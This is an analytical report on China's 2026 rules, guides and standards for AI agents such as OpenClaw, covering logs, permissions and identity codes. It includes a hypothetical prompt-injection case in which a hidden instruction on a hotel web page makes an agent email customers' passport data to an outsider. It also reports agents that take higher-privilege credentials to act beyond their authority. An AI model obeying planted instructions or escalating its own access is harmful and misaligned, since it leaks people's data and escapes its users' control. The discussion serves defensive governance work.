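赵精武 (2026), a law scholar at Beihang University, argues in the Legal Daily article *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* that cybersecurity duties for agents should be divided among developers, providers, deployers and users according to how much control each has over the risk in a given case. He says regulators can no longer put the main duties on developers and providers simply because those two have the most control. Users grant permissions carelessly, some bypass providers' limits to get more functions, and outsiders plant malicious instructions on web pages that agents read.

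That seems fair to a user who has deliberately removed a safeguard. It is harder on the traveller, who may not understand what she is granting. To address this, 赵精武 wants developers and providers to explain in simple terms what an operation is for and what could go wrong. He also wants logs and behaviour audits, so that people can prove afterwards what happened. But if the traveller downloaded the code herself, there may be no company able to explain anything to her.

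Regulators have started to close part of this gap. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that the standards authority had approved work on a mandatory security standard for agents, though the standard would cover only products and services offered to the public.

### The alerts of February and March 2026

No provider was clearly responsible for user notices, so state bodies warned users directly. MIIT issued the first alert in early February, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, and several more followed within two weeks in March. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) describes the advice from MIIT's vulnerability platform, and GMT8 Press' *National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center* (2026) covers the warning to industry. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) covers the joint guidelines released at the end of the month.

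| Date | Issuer | Risk | Advice or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 February | MIIT | Weak security settings that expose users to attacks and data leaks | Take stricter precautions |
| 10 March | National emergency response centre (CNCERT) | "Extremely fragile" default settings, misread commands, malicious plugins, known flaws | Control network access, protect passwords and keys, check where plugins come from, install patches |
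| By 11 March | Notices to government agencies, state companies and large banks, as reported by Bloomberg | Security of office devices | Do not install OpenClaw; some recipients had to report existing copies |
| 11 March | MIIT's vulnerability platform | Flaws affecting offices, IT operations, personal assistants and financial trading | "Six dos and six don'ts", including official updates, minimal internet exposure and least privilege |
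| 13 March (reported) | National industrial information security centre | Unclear trust boundaries, many access channels and lasting memory in industrial systems | Warning that missing permission controls or audits leave systems open to abuse |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China | Installations exposed to the public internet | Separate recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers |

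The Alliance published its own warning on 12 March, and the national centre for cybersecurity notifications followed on 13 March. China's central bank also warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) notes that CNCERT is under the CAC, so users received similar advice from organisations under two different regulators within a day.

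The default settings were a serious weakness. According to the university's notice, the gateway in older versions accepted connections from any network, rather than only from the computer it ran on. The notice cites monitoring data showing that more than 340,000 copies worldwide were reachable from the public internet. The figure doesn't show how many were attacked, but a user who kept the defaults could have left her computer open to strangers.

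Most of the advice was about defending against attackers. Global Times reports that CNCERT's alert of 10 March also covered "misoperation", in which the agent misunderstands its user and deletes emails or important business data. Patches and closed ports don't prevent such mistakes. Least privilege helps, because an agent can't delete a file it has no access to, but it also makes the agent less useful. Fu's agent could impress its audience only because he had given it access to his website and his WeChat account.

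None of these public alerts banned the program. The reported limits on government and banks came in separate notices, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies (2)* (2026). Some organisations had to report existing copies to their superiors for checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that certain employees were not allowed to install the program even on personal phones that used the company's network. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

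Some headlines also overstated what followed by calling it a "ban". Wei and colleagues describe trials of OpenClaw in finance, manufacturing and government that used private installations, isolated networks and minimal permissions. The authorities seem to have objected to employees installing the program on their own, but to have allowed controlled use.

### The Alliance's guide

The Alliance released its guide in April, according to GMT8 Press' *"OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide" officially released* (2026). The guide is voluntary industry guidance. Companies that sell models or cloud services, including Tencent Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, helped write it alongside a state research academy. It covers OpenClaw, modified versions and agents of similar design.

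The guide has one checklist for users, meaning the people and companies that run an agent, and another for the businesses that supply, install or host it. It is useful mainly because it doesn't assume a single provider. Individual users are directly responsible for their own data and for the consequences of how they use the agent. Suppliers should explain the main settings, the risks and each side's responsibilities prominently and clearly.

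The guidance's three principles are trustworthy operation, controllable permissions and traceable risk. Trustworthy operation means that people can verify and control what the agent does, so that it doesn't follow planted instructions or act without authorisation. Controllable permissions means giving the agent only the access its task needs, granting that access in levels and reviewing it regularly. Traceable risk means recording operations, data flows and incidents from installation to retirement, so that an investigator can work out who was responsible.

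Under the instructions on permissions, a supplier should limit which networks and business systems an agent can reach, which files it can read, change or delete, and which plugins it can load. The supplier should also switch off high-risk tools by default. The user should check these settings before starting and review them every month or quarter, removing idle accounts, expired access tokens and unused plugins.

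Under the guide, a person should confirm any change to important files or settings, any transfer of money and any release of sensitive data. The user should also list high-risk operations in advance, name someone responsible for each level of risk and set how long an authorisation lasts. If the traveller had authorised cancellations for one afternoon, her agent couldn't use that permission three months later. The guide's examples don't include cancelling a ticket, so she would have to add it to her list.

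The guide recommends logging user instructions, conversations, tool calls and system operations, and keeping the key logs for at least six months. That period matches the one in the Cybersecurity Law, but the contents are much closer to what someone would need to trace an agent's action. The log would show that the traveller asked a question and that the agent sent a cancellation. Because the guide also calls for traceable authorisations, the records should show whether she approved the cancellation.

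Such a log is harder to protect on a home computer. The guide recommends protecting logs against changes and deletion, but an agent with full access to the computer might be able to delete its own records. A company can send copies to a separate server, but an individual probably won't unless the supplier has set this up.

The guide also recommends that, before anything goes wrong, users set alarm thresholds and appoint a security administrator who knows how to halt the agent, disable its passwords and keys, and isolate the machine it runs on. Closing the chat window isn't enough, since tasks may continue in the background and other services may still accept the agent's keys. When a user retires an agent, the guide suggests trying the cancelled keys to confirm they no longer work.

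### TC260's practice guide

TC260 consulted on its own guide from 31 March to 15 April and issued it on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* notes that the guide covers assessing, deploying, running and retiring agents, for both individuals and organisations. As a practice guide, it is advice, although MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) describes its contents as requirements.

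| Subject | Alliance guide (April 2026) | TC260 practice guide (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | People and companies that use agents, and businesses that supply, install or host them | Individuals and organisations that deploy or use agents |
| Logs | Instructions, conversations, tool calls and system operations; key logs for at least six months | Choose products with audit logs |
| Least privilege | Limits on networks, systems, files, interfaces and plugins, with regular reviews | Strict permission controls throughout the agent's life |
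| Confirmation | A person confirms important deletions and changes, payments and releases of sensitive data | Decide in advance which high-risk operations need confirmation |
| Stopping and retiring | Halt the agent, disable its keys and isolate the machine; on retirement, end all processes and remove access | On retirement, securely erase all data |

TC260's guide carries more weight because the committee writes the standards that regulators use. Both guides call for a person to decide before an agent takes a dangerous action, which none of the rules on filing, labelling or AI companions do.

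Their advice on retiring agents could conflict. A company that erased everything on the day it shut down an agent would also erase the logs that the Alliance recommends keeping for six months. TC260's January 2026 draft on the use of AI in general offers a sensible solution. It would have organisations destroy data beyond recovery but archive the minimum they need to keep, in isolated storage and for a stated period. The draft also calls for one-click takeover, rollback to an earlier version and emergency shutdown where AI could affect life or property.

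### Grading and reporting a failure

TC260 published a guide on responding to generative AI incidents on 22 September 2025, before OpenClaw came out. It covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. Under the guide, companies grade an incident by the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society.

| Level | Severity | Example |
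|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | None given in the newsletter |
| 4 | General | None given in the newsletter |

The guide then covers preparation, monitoring, response and review. Before an incident, the company sets up a response team and runs drills. During an incident, it grades the incident, reports to regulators and contains the damage, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model. Afterwards, it audits what happened and updates its plans.

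These categories cover leaks better than mistaken actions. An agent that cancels a ticket without asking, for example, has not produced harmful content, leaked data or been attacked. AI Safety in China also notes that the guide doesn't address loss of control.

The deadlines come from the CAC's separate measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. An ordinary network operator has four hours to report an incident of level 3 or above to the provincial cyberspace office. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. A leak of personal information reaches level 3 when it affects 1 million people, level 2 at 10 million and level 1 at 100 million, though financial loss or disruption can also raise the level.

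A hypothetical travel agency, Heron Travel, runs OpenClaw on an office computer with access to email and shared files. An employee asks the agent to summarise a hotel's web page. The page contains a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to email the newest customer file to an outside address. The agent does so, and a stranger receives the names, phone numbers and passport numbers of 40,000 people.

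This is a data security incident, although an attack caused it. The data are sensitive, which counts toward a more severe grade. The agency loses little business because it can still take bookings, and the harm falls on its customers, who may become targets for fraud. The 40,000 people affected are far below the CAC's threshold even for level 3, although the word "mass" in TC260's example might suggest level 2. Level 4 is the most likely grade because TC260's guide closely follows existing practice on cybersecurity incidents. If the file held 2 million customers, the same mistake would reach level 3, and the agency would have four hours to report it.

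Even at Level 4, the Personal Information Protection Law requires the agency to act immediately and notify the authorities. The agency must also tell its customers unless it has effectively prevented any harm. These duties fit a self-installed agent better than the generative AI rules do, because they apply to Heron Travel as the business that holds the data, even though it isn't an AI provider.

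But the agency first has to notice the leak. An ordinary email log would show only an employee's account sending an attachment, which happens every day. The log described in the Alliance's guide would include the request for a summary, the text of the hotel's page, the opening of the customer file and the outgoing email, and the order of these events would reveal the planted instruction. The agency should copy that log before anyone wipes the computer. If the agency had followed the guide's advice on confirmation, the agent would have had to ask before sending the file, and the employee, who only wanted a summary of the hotel's page, would have had good reason to refuse.

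## The May 2026 policy on agents

The guides on running OpenClaw tell users to decide in advance which operations need a person's approval, but give few criteria for doing so. Under the general principle in the agent Opinions of 8 May 2026, only the user may make some decisions, the agent may make others with the user's authorisation, and it may make the rest alone.

That principle is one of 38 items. In the full translation by Geopolitechs, four cover technology and standards, ten (items 5 to 14) cover safety and governance, nineteen describe uses the government wants to encourage, and five concern industry growth.

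### Three classes of decision

Item 6 classifies decisions rather than whole tasks, and a single task can involve several kinds of decision. Xinhua describes a phone agent that is told "I'm going home at 6 p.m., book me a car", works out the time and destination, opens a ride-hailing service and picks the type of car and the route. The user authorised a ride, but the agent chose the type of car by itself, which affects the price.

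Item 6 gives no examples, so the table is one interpretation of how it would apply to six everyday actions.

| Action | Likely class | What item 6 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing fares for a trip | Agent alone | Whether the agent may give airlines the user's name to get a quote |
| Paying the monthly electricity bill | User's authorisation | Whether one permission covers every month, and up to what amount |
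| Cancelling a flight | User's authorisation | Whether a question about refunds can count as permission to cancel |
| Deleting old photos | User's authorisation | Whether the lack of a backup makes this a decision for the user only |
| Posting on social media in the user's name | User's authorisation, or user only | Whether she has to approve the exact words |
| Agreeing to have a tooth removed | User only | Whether the agent may still book the appointment |

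Companies have had to answer some of these questions in their products, and have done so differently. *阿宝、小微和豆包* (张颖, 2026) compares the agents of Alipay, WeChat and Doubao. Alipay's agent, Abao, asks for separate confirmation of sensitive operations such as payments, so the electricity bill would need approval every month. WeChat's agent doesn't post to the user's feed or send mass messages, which in effect reserves those actions for the user.

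Alipay and WeChat also differ on what counts as authorisation. A user who switches to Alipay's AI version authorises Abao by default to call on every mini-program (a small app inside Alipay) and to read the user's bills, orders and utility payments. To narrow this, the user has to turn off permissions one by one in the settings, which 张颖 expects most people never to do. WeChat leaves data sharing between services off by default. Item 6 requires authorisation for some decisions but sets no standard for how a user gives it, so Alipay could argue that one tap is enough.

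If a permission is broad enough, the difference between an authorised decision and an autonomous one almost disappears. A user who tells her agent to "handle my travel" has technically authorised the cancellation of her flight. The payment industry has started to deal with this problem. On 24 August the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a self-regulatory pact for its members, which include banks and payment companies. According to Yicai, the association expects agent payments to develop in three stages:

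- the agent helps with a payment
- the agent pays by itself under conditions set in advance
- the agent pays by itself under broad conditions

Members should report to the association before they offer either kind of autonomous payment to the public. They should also set the limits of the user's authorisation in an agreement, verify that the user intends the transaction, cap the amounts, and provide human customer service and a way to reverse errors. The payment service provider is responsible for the safety of the user's money. An analyst told Yicai that most current products still only help with transactions, so the pact's strictest provisions apply mainly to future services.

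Item 6 doesn't specify when the user must learn of an agent's autonomous actions, or when she can exercise her final say over them. An airline's agent could tell the traveller about the cancellation one second after making it, by which time the airline might already have sold her seat. When an action can't be reversed, the final say is useful only if the user can refuse beforehand. An undo function may be enough for reversible actions, and item 2 calls for tools that can detect, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour.

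These protections all belong to the user, who may not be the person the decision affects. Item 21 encourages agents that identify risks in credit approval. If a bank runs such an agent, the bank is the user and keeps the right to make the final decision, while item 6 gives the loan applicant no protection. Item 6 also gives none to a resident whose application goes through an agent at a government office, a use that item 29 encourages.

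Item 6 doesn't specify who should draw the boundaries between the three classes. Regulators could set them in a rule, providers in their default settings, or users in their own lists. For now, providers mostly set them.

### Limits on behaviour, and records of it

Item 7 calls for "behavioral guardrails" and rules embedded in the software. A guardrail is most useful outside the language model. An airline could instruct its agent never to cancel a booking without the traveller's approval, but the model might fail to follow the instruction. If the booking system rejects any cancellation that lacks a code from the traveller's phone, that failure won't cancel the booking.

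On 6 November 2026 the China Industrial Internet Research Institute published ten risks in the use of agents, including autonomous action beyond an agent's authority. As 人民网 (2026) reports in *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了*, an agent that runs into a limit may search for a password or credential with higher privileges and continue its task without asking the user. This can trigger a deletion or another high-risk operation and leaves no approval record. A log that stored only approvals would therefore miss the actions an investigator most needs to see.

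Item 7 also suggests exploring blockchain, a record that several parties hold in identical copies. Each new entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the codes that follow no longer match. If the airline and the agent's provider both wrote to such a record, neither could change its account of the cancellation without the other being able to tell. The shared record would also show the order of events, which their separate logs might not.

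A blockchain preserves errors too, so if the agent mistakenly recorded the traveller's question as a request to cancel, that mistake would stay in the record. Storing her original words would be more useful, but a permanent copy would be hard to reconcile with her right to have personal information deleted. One solution is to keep the conversation in an ordinary log and put only its hash, a short code computed from the text, on the blockchain. The hash would show whether the conversation had later been changed without revealing what she wrote.

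### Alerts, joint review and the duty to be candid

Items 9 and 10 deal with dangers from an agent's components and from its misuse. An airline might build its agent from one company's model, another company's payment interface and a volunteer's free calendar plugin. If a researcher discovers that the plugin leaks passwords, the airline needs to hear about it quickly, but it may have no contract with the volunteer. The alerts in item 9 are meant for such cases, though item 9 sets no deadline for reporting a flaw. It also calls for security standards that cover an agent from development to maintenance.

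The joint review by people and machines in item 10 is meant to stop agents from launching automated attacks, invading privacy, spreading false information or committing fraud. Software would normally screen all activity and send doubtful cases to a person. That could work well against an agent that messages thousands of strangers about a fake investment, but it would work less well for the traveller, because her cancellation looks like any other. To find anything suspicious, the software would have to compare the agent's action with her original question.

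Two later items come closer to user notices. Item 13 calls for more public education about the risks of agents, and for user agreements and platform rules that clearly set out each side's rights and responsibilities. Item 14 proposes credit evaluations of agent companies, with lawful penalties for conduct such as false advertising and hiding information about defects. An airline that hid the fact that its agent sometimes cancelled bookings could therefore lose credit standing. But industry bodies would run the evaluations and companies would join voluntarily, so the airline could choose not to take part.

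### Governance by level of risk

Item 11 provides for heavier regulation in sensitive sectors and key industries, where the CAC and the relevant sector regulators are to decide which uses of agents to permit and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, it relies on companies' own compliance assessments, information reporting, platforms' rules and industry self-regulation.

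Filing and testing mostly happen before launch, while a recall applies to a product already in use. The Opinions don't explain what recalling an agent would involve. A provider could switch off a dangerous function, restore an earlier version or shut the agent down. It could do any of these quickly for an agent running on its own servers. Copies of an open-source agent on private laptops would be much harder to recall, because the developer may not know who has them.

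It is also unclear which category many agents fall into. The traveller's booking agent could reasonably fall into the lighter one, although item 3 might suggest strict treatment for an airline, since it lists transport with healthcare, media and public security among the sectors where the government supports mandatory standards. The transport uses in item 19 are traffic supervision, emergency dispatch and vehicle management, while reservations and after-sales service appear under commercial services in item 24.

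The sector alone is a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do. Xinhua reports that an agent in a district of Wuhan sorts residents' requests, assigns the work and drafts replies. Geopolitechs expects government services like this to face strict requirements, yet a wrongly sorted request is usually easy to correct. An agent that decided who received a housing subsidy would work in the same sector and could do far more harm. Item 11 refers to potential impact as well as to the setting, so regulators could treat the two agents differently.

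### What the Opinions require of a company

The Opinions contain no date of entry into force, no definition of a violation and no penalties of their own. Their last part tasks the three issuing bodies with coordinating the work, developing indicators to evaluate it and adjusting it over time. A CAC official said the three bodies would next improve supporting policies and push forward the key tasks. The document therefore directs agencies to develop rules and programmes, and does not itself impose duties on an airline or a software company.

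The Opinions still influence some organisations more than others. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, describes them as a supporting document for the government's August 2025 policy on spreading AI through the economy. His comments appear in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of an analysis by Caixin. He thinks the text is aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and major platform companies, which need rules for their pilot projects and rollouts. A state-owned airline might well treat the Opinions as an instruction, while a private start-up would probably feel less pressure to follow them.

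The measures on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. People often mistake this for the date the Opinions became enforceable, which is understandable because Doubao and Qwen closed features they called "agents" at about the same time.

The Opinions also do not set three risk tiers for 19 sectors, a claim that combines unrelated parts of the text. The number three comes from item 6, which is about who makes a decision and doesn't rank risks. Item 11 does deal with risk, but it describes two broad approaches. The number 19 comes from items 15 to 33, which the CAC calls "typical application scenarios". These are uses the government wants to promote, such as farming, tourism and scientific research, and the list doesn't assign them risk levels.

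Item 11 of the policy plans filing only for agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, not for every agent. Regulators still have to decide which uses it will cover. Many agents already need a filing or registration under older rules on algorithms and generative AI.

*Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes agents as "barred" from using data advantages or humanlike techniques to spread harmful values or exploit users, but in the translation of item 5, preventing such conduct is only one of the goals of future policies and ethical norms. Some of this conduct is already illegal under other rules, such as the companion measures, but a regulator would have to rely on those rules rather than item 5 to punish it.

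### The ethics review measures

Item 5 also calls for coordination with AI ethics review, which does have binding rules in MIIT's trial measures of early April 2026. An ethics committee examines a project, and outside experts then review certain kinds of project again, including highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

Suppose a hospital plans to use an agent that sets patients' insulin doses. The committee could ask what happens if a glucose reading is wrong, whether a nurse can override the dose and what the agent records. The outside experts would then examine the project again. These reviews give people a chance to change the design or stop the project before any patient receives a dose.

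The words "highly autonomous" may matter most in practice. If the hospital's agent only recommended a dose and a nurse had to approve it, the hospital could argue that the system wasn't highly autonomous and skip the outside experts. An approval step would often be an improvement, but a nurse with 200 recommendations to approve in a shift might accept them all without checking. The system would then be nearly as autonomous as it was without the approval step, yet it would avoid the stricter review.

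A committee could also determine which decisions a particular agent must leave to people, a question item 6 does not settle. Its conclusions would cover only that project, however, and two hospitals' committees might decide differently about the same agent.

### Deployment first, or a base for binding duties

Geopolitechs describes the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and much of the text supports this reading. Half of the items promote particular uses, and the government's adoption target for agents and similar applications rises to over 90% by 2030. Beijing also treats agents as a strategic industry. About two weeks before the Opinions came out, the authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent.

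The same commentary reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents exaggerated. They argue that people can still impose hard limits through quotas on computing power, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. These limits work well against some dangers, particularly an agent that tries to acquire ever more money or computing power, but they do less to prevent ordinary mistakes. A credit ceiling wouldn't have saved the traveller's booking, because cancelling a ticket can be free. Blocking the agent's access to bookings would have saved it, but then the agent couldn't change a flight when she wanted it to.

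On the other reading, the Opinions are a step toward binding duties. They provide an official definition, identify filing, testing and recalls as future tools, and support mandatory standards in four sectors. Wang expects narrow laws on typical risks, which lawmakers can pass faster than a general statute. Wang also thinks policy documents and later legislation will settle the common legal questions.

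The two readings are compatible, because unreliable agents are also a commercial problem. Xinhua cites survey data in which the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. It also cites a global KPMG report in which 88% of the companies surveyed had built agents into their systems but only 24% had made a return on the investment. The obstacles Xinhua lists include unstable performance on long tasks, privacy leaks and unauthorised operations. A government that wants agents in most companies therefore has a reason to regulate them. Still, "deployment first" describes the May text better, since it encourages specific uses immediately and leaves most specific duties for later.

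### The rules that followed

By December 2026, regulators had turned some of these ideas into requirements for phones and other devices. MIIT's notice of 6 November covers devices with preinstalled agents, and a 人民网 article on it quotes a definition of an agent that matches the one in the Opinions. The match suggests that the Opinions influenced the notice, but neither that article nor Xinhua's report describes the notice as an implementing rule for the Opinions.

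Besides the compatibility tests and identity codes, makers must have their devices assessed for fraud risks, and the devices they sell must match the ones that passed the tests. After a major change to a device, the maker must report the change to MIIT and test the device again, according to 每日经济新闻.

The notice also covers upgrades sent over the internet, which can quickly give an agent new powers. 李雁争 (2026) writes in *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* that some makers used to release new functions first and complete the paperwork afterwards. Makers must now send MIIT a plan beforehand, with the timing, scale, users affected and safety measures. 人民网 adds that the maker must submit a report after the upgrade, and that experts evaluate it before the service formally opens to users. That sequence suggests a limited trial followed by a general release.

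This fills a gap in the model filing rules, which don't clearly require a new assessment when a provider gives an existing chatbot the ability to act. But it does so only for agents preinstalled on a device. An airline that adds a cancellation function to its website's agent has no comparable duty under the notice.

The notice also covers the company whose app the agent operates, which item 6 leaves out. App developers are to declare by electronic signature whether they allow agents to use their apps, and an agent may not force its way into an app without that consent. This seems to conflict with the approach Doubao announced in September for its phone agent. Doubao gave developers 30 days to choose among seven kinds of restriction, after which it would gradually give the agent access to the apps of those who hadn't refused, in an order based on risk. 张颖 had already questioned whether silence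 could legally count as consent, and under the November notice it apparently doesn't.

The first phone in this category, Nubia's NaviX Ultra, reached the market before these rules existed. It carries the Doubao assistant, received its network licence on 1 September (科技日报, 2026, *全球首款AI智能体手机获入网许可*), and went on sale two weeks later. Its maker had completed a model filing and the ordinary licensing procedure. The new duties would presumably apply to the phone's later upgrades.

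Some in the industry want the rules to go further. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance in Beijing, told 李雁争 that independent security audits should be part of a mandatory standard for network access. He also wants agents to process data on the device where possible and to delete anything sent to the cloud as soon as they have used it. That would protect the traveller's privacy, but if her phone kept no log, deleting the cloud data would also erase the evidence that she had only asked a question.

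## Standards for identifying agents and tracing what they do

Even a complete log may not show whose instruction an agent was following. Suppose the traveller's assistant passes the job to ClaimFinch, an invented refund agent from another company, and ClaimFinch logs in to the booking system and cancels her ticket. The airline's server records the time, the cancellation and a valid credential, the digital proof of identity that an agent presents when it logs in. But the credential belongs to ClaimFinch, which acts for thousands of people, so the entry doesn't show that the job came from the traveller's assistant, or that she had only asked a question.

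Many companies would have an even poorer record. According to figures cited in *AI Identity*, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared access keys, and the rest let them use people's credentials. If five agents share a key, the log doesn't show which one used it.

The word "identity" also covers several different things. The paper distinguishes four, which the table applies to the refund.

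| Kind of identity | What it identifies | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained model | The language model that ClaimFinch runs on |
| Agent | A model set up with particular instructions, tools and credentials | ClaimFinch |
| Workload | One running copy of the software | The copy of ClaimFinch that handled this refund |
| Delegated | Permission from a person or organisation | The traveller's permission to look into a refund |

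The airline's log identifies the agent, but a dispute would depend on which permissions had been delegated to it. OAuth 2.0, a widely used method for letting one program act for a user in another, handles a single handover well, but no deployed standard can verify a chain of several. Each handover should narrow the permission. If the traveller had allowed her assistant only to read the refund rules, the assistant couldn't have given ClaimFinch the power to cancel, and the booking system could have refused the command. For that to work, the airline must be able to check every handover back to her.

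### The interconnection standard

China's GB/Z 185-2026 series deals mainly with agents' own identities. The standards authorities presented it at a press conference on 26 June 2026, although PlusStd's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, dates the part on identity codes to 22 May. An early newspaper report, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026), gives the total as eight documents, but the official series has seven.

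| Part | Subject | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | How users, agents, identity services, connection services and tools fit together |
| 2 | Identity code | How to encode, assign and manage codes |
| 3 | Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and identity checks |
| 4 | Agent description | How to describe an agent's abilities, and publish and update the description |
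| 5 | Discovery | How agents find one another |
| 6 | Interaction | Exchanges between two agents, within a group, or a mixture of both |
| 7 | Tool invocation | Processes and data formats for using outside tools |

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how an agent gets its identity. A registration service verifies the agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues credentials. Anyone could copy the code, so the agent needs a credential to prove that the code is its own. The service can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity. Before two agents start work, each must check the other's identity, and the result determines what access they get.

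ClaimFinch can use the description of abilities to advertise that it handles refunds. MIIT expects users to be able to see an agent's identity, functions and level of trust. This information would help the traveller choose an agent, but a verified identity doesn't prove that ClaimFinch handles refunds well.

Existing international protocols do not settle much of this. *AI Identity* reports that MCP, which connects agents to tools, deliberately leaves identity out of its scope, and that Google's A2A, which connects agents to each other, leaves authorisation to other protocols. MIIT cites the lack of an international consensus as one reason for the Chinese series. But its explanation does not cover how a user's permission would pass from one agent to the next, which is the problem in the traveller's case.

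### Whether companies have to use it

The series is voluntary. Zhu Meina, a standards official, told the press conference that issuing guidance first leaves room for different technical approaches and for trial and error, according to the financial newspaper 证券时报. She also said the authorities would make the identity code standards mandatory at a suitable time, and speed up standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them.

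SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a briefing for European organisations, says that pilots will come before the mandatory version. It warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a Chinese identifier. The warning is reasonable for a foreign company planning a product, but the authorities have announced no date. For tracing, the audit standards may matter more than the codes because they could specify what a log must contain, but it is unclear whether they will be mandatory.

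The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body, led the drafting. It had recruited the first pilot users, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, by December 2025, and more than 50 companies were running pilots by June 2026. In July, the first batch of codes went to over 2,000 agents in key industries, CCTV News reported. That is a small number compared with the chatbot characters Shanghai's cyberspace office had removed the month before, which were about seven times as many.

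Having a code also doesn't mean an agent can work with agents from other companies. In November, Ao Li, a vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), told 科技日报 that connections across companies and platforms were still undergoing technical verification. The traveller's assistant would therefore be unlikely to hire ClaimFinch through this system yet.

Adoption could speed up for commercial reasons. The industry pact of 4 November commits its signatories to developing agent registration, agent discovery and compatibility between protocols. The commitment to compatibility suggests that they expect more than one protocol to survive. The agent Opinions had already proposed a registration platform, and MIIT's licensing notice gives the codes some force on phones and other devices with preinstalled agents.

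### One request between two agents

*Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, describes the exchange between agents in more detail and shows where records could arise. It divides the system into almost the same five domains as the national standard. But it is a separate, individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, so it can't establish what the Chinese series requires.

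In the table, the traveller asks, "Can I get my money back?" Her assistant turns this into the task "Obtain a refund for this booking" and gives it to ClaimFinch. The draft doesn't specify what a log must contain, so the middle column lists what could be logged at each step.

| Step | What the record could show | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimFinch registers | Its code, provider, credentials and described abilities | Anything about the traveller |
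| The traveller makes her request | Her exact question, in the assistant's log | Any permission she didn't express |
| The assistant looks for help | The ability it searched for and the ranked list of agents it received | Why it chose ClaimFinch |
| The agents check each other | Both codes, and whether the credentials were valid at that moment | What either agent would do next |
| The assistant assigns the task | The words "Obtain a refund for this booking" | Her original question, unless the assistant passes it on |
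| ClaimFinch uses the booking system | ClaimFinch's credential and the command to cancel | The assistant's instruction and the traveller's question |
| ClaimFinch reports back | Confirmation of the cancellation | Whether she learned of it in time to object |

The mistake happened when the assistant rephrased a question as an order. To find it, an investigator has to compare the traveller's words with the task that ClaimFinch received. The assistant's company may have both, ClaimFinch's company has only the task, and the airline has neither. A shared task number, sent with every message and to the booking system, would let the investigator match the three logs. Passing on the permission itself, in a form the airline could verify, would be even better.

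The code could help if one copy of ClaimFinch had a faulty update. In the design by Liu and colleagues, it may contain the registration centre, the provider, a serial number for the agent and its running copy, and a check code. The serial number could identify the faulty copy. But people can copy a model's weights and run them in many places at once, and *AI Identity* points out that nobody can ensure a copy is unique without tying it to particular hardware.

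Records are harder to follow when several agents work together. One agent can send a message to several others through a shared queue. If three agents receive "Sort out the refund" and one of them cancels the ticket, the log has to show which agents received the message as well as which one acted on it.

The draft makes monitoring optional. If an operator wants it, agents and services export their logs so the operator can find faults or audit behaviour. Companies can already do much of this internally. Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice-president, told 科技日报 that Tencent brings agents into a single system of accounts and permissions and records their data access, tool calls and tasks. Such a system works well as long as the whole job stays inside one company.

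### Security standards in preparation

TC260's 90-page report on agent safety, from spring 2026, covers more than the interconnection series. According to AI Safety in China, it groups risks by four abilities (perception, planning, memory and action) and identifies 11 threats, with measures against each. Most are near-term dangers such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread from one system to another. ClaimFinch's cancellation would be unauthorised tool use. If the assistant then cancelled her hotel because she no longer had a flight, the failure would have spread.

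The report also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in a system, which suggests some concern about loss of control. It proposes eight standards and gives priority to six over the next one to two years. A basic security framework comes first, and the others include:

- security testing and evaluation
- secure connections between agents
- security when several agents work together
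- security grades for agent applications

Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so it is well informed about the committee's plans but not a detached observer of them.

TC260's draft guide on agent interaction security covers similar ground to two of these proposals. The consultation ran from 29 July to 12 August, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists no final version. The tracker counts cloud services, e-commerce platforms and telecoms companies among the affected businesses, as well as AI developers, so an airline's cloud supplier might have to consider the guide too. The guide would not be binding even in its final form, despite the word "requirements" in its title. It may give companies something to work from while the slower national standards are being prepared.

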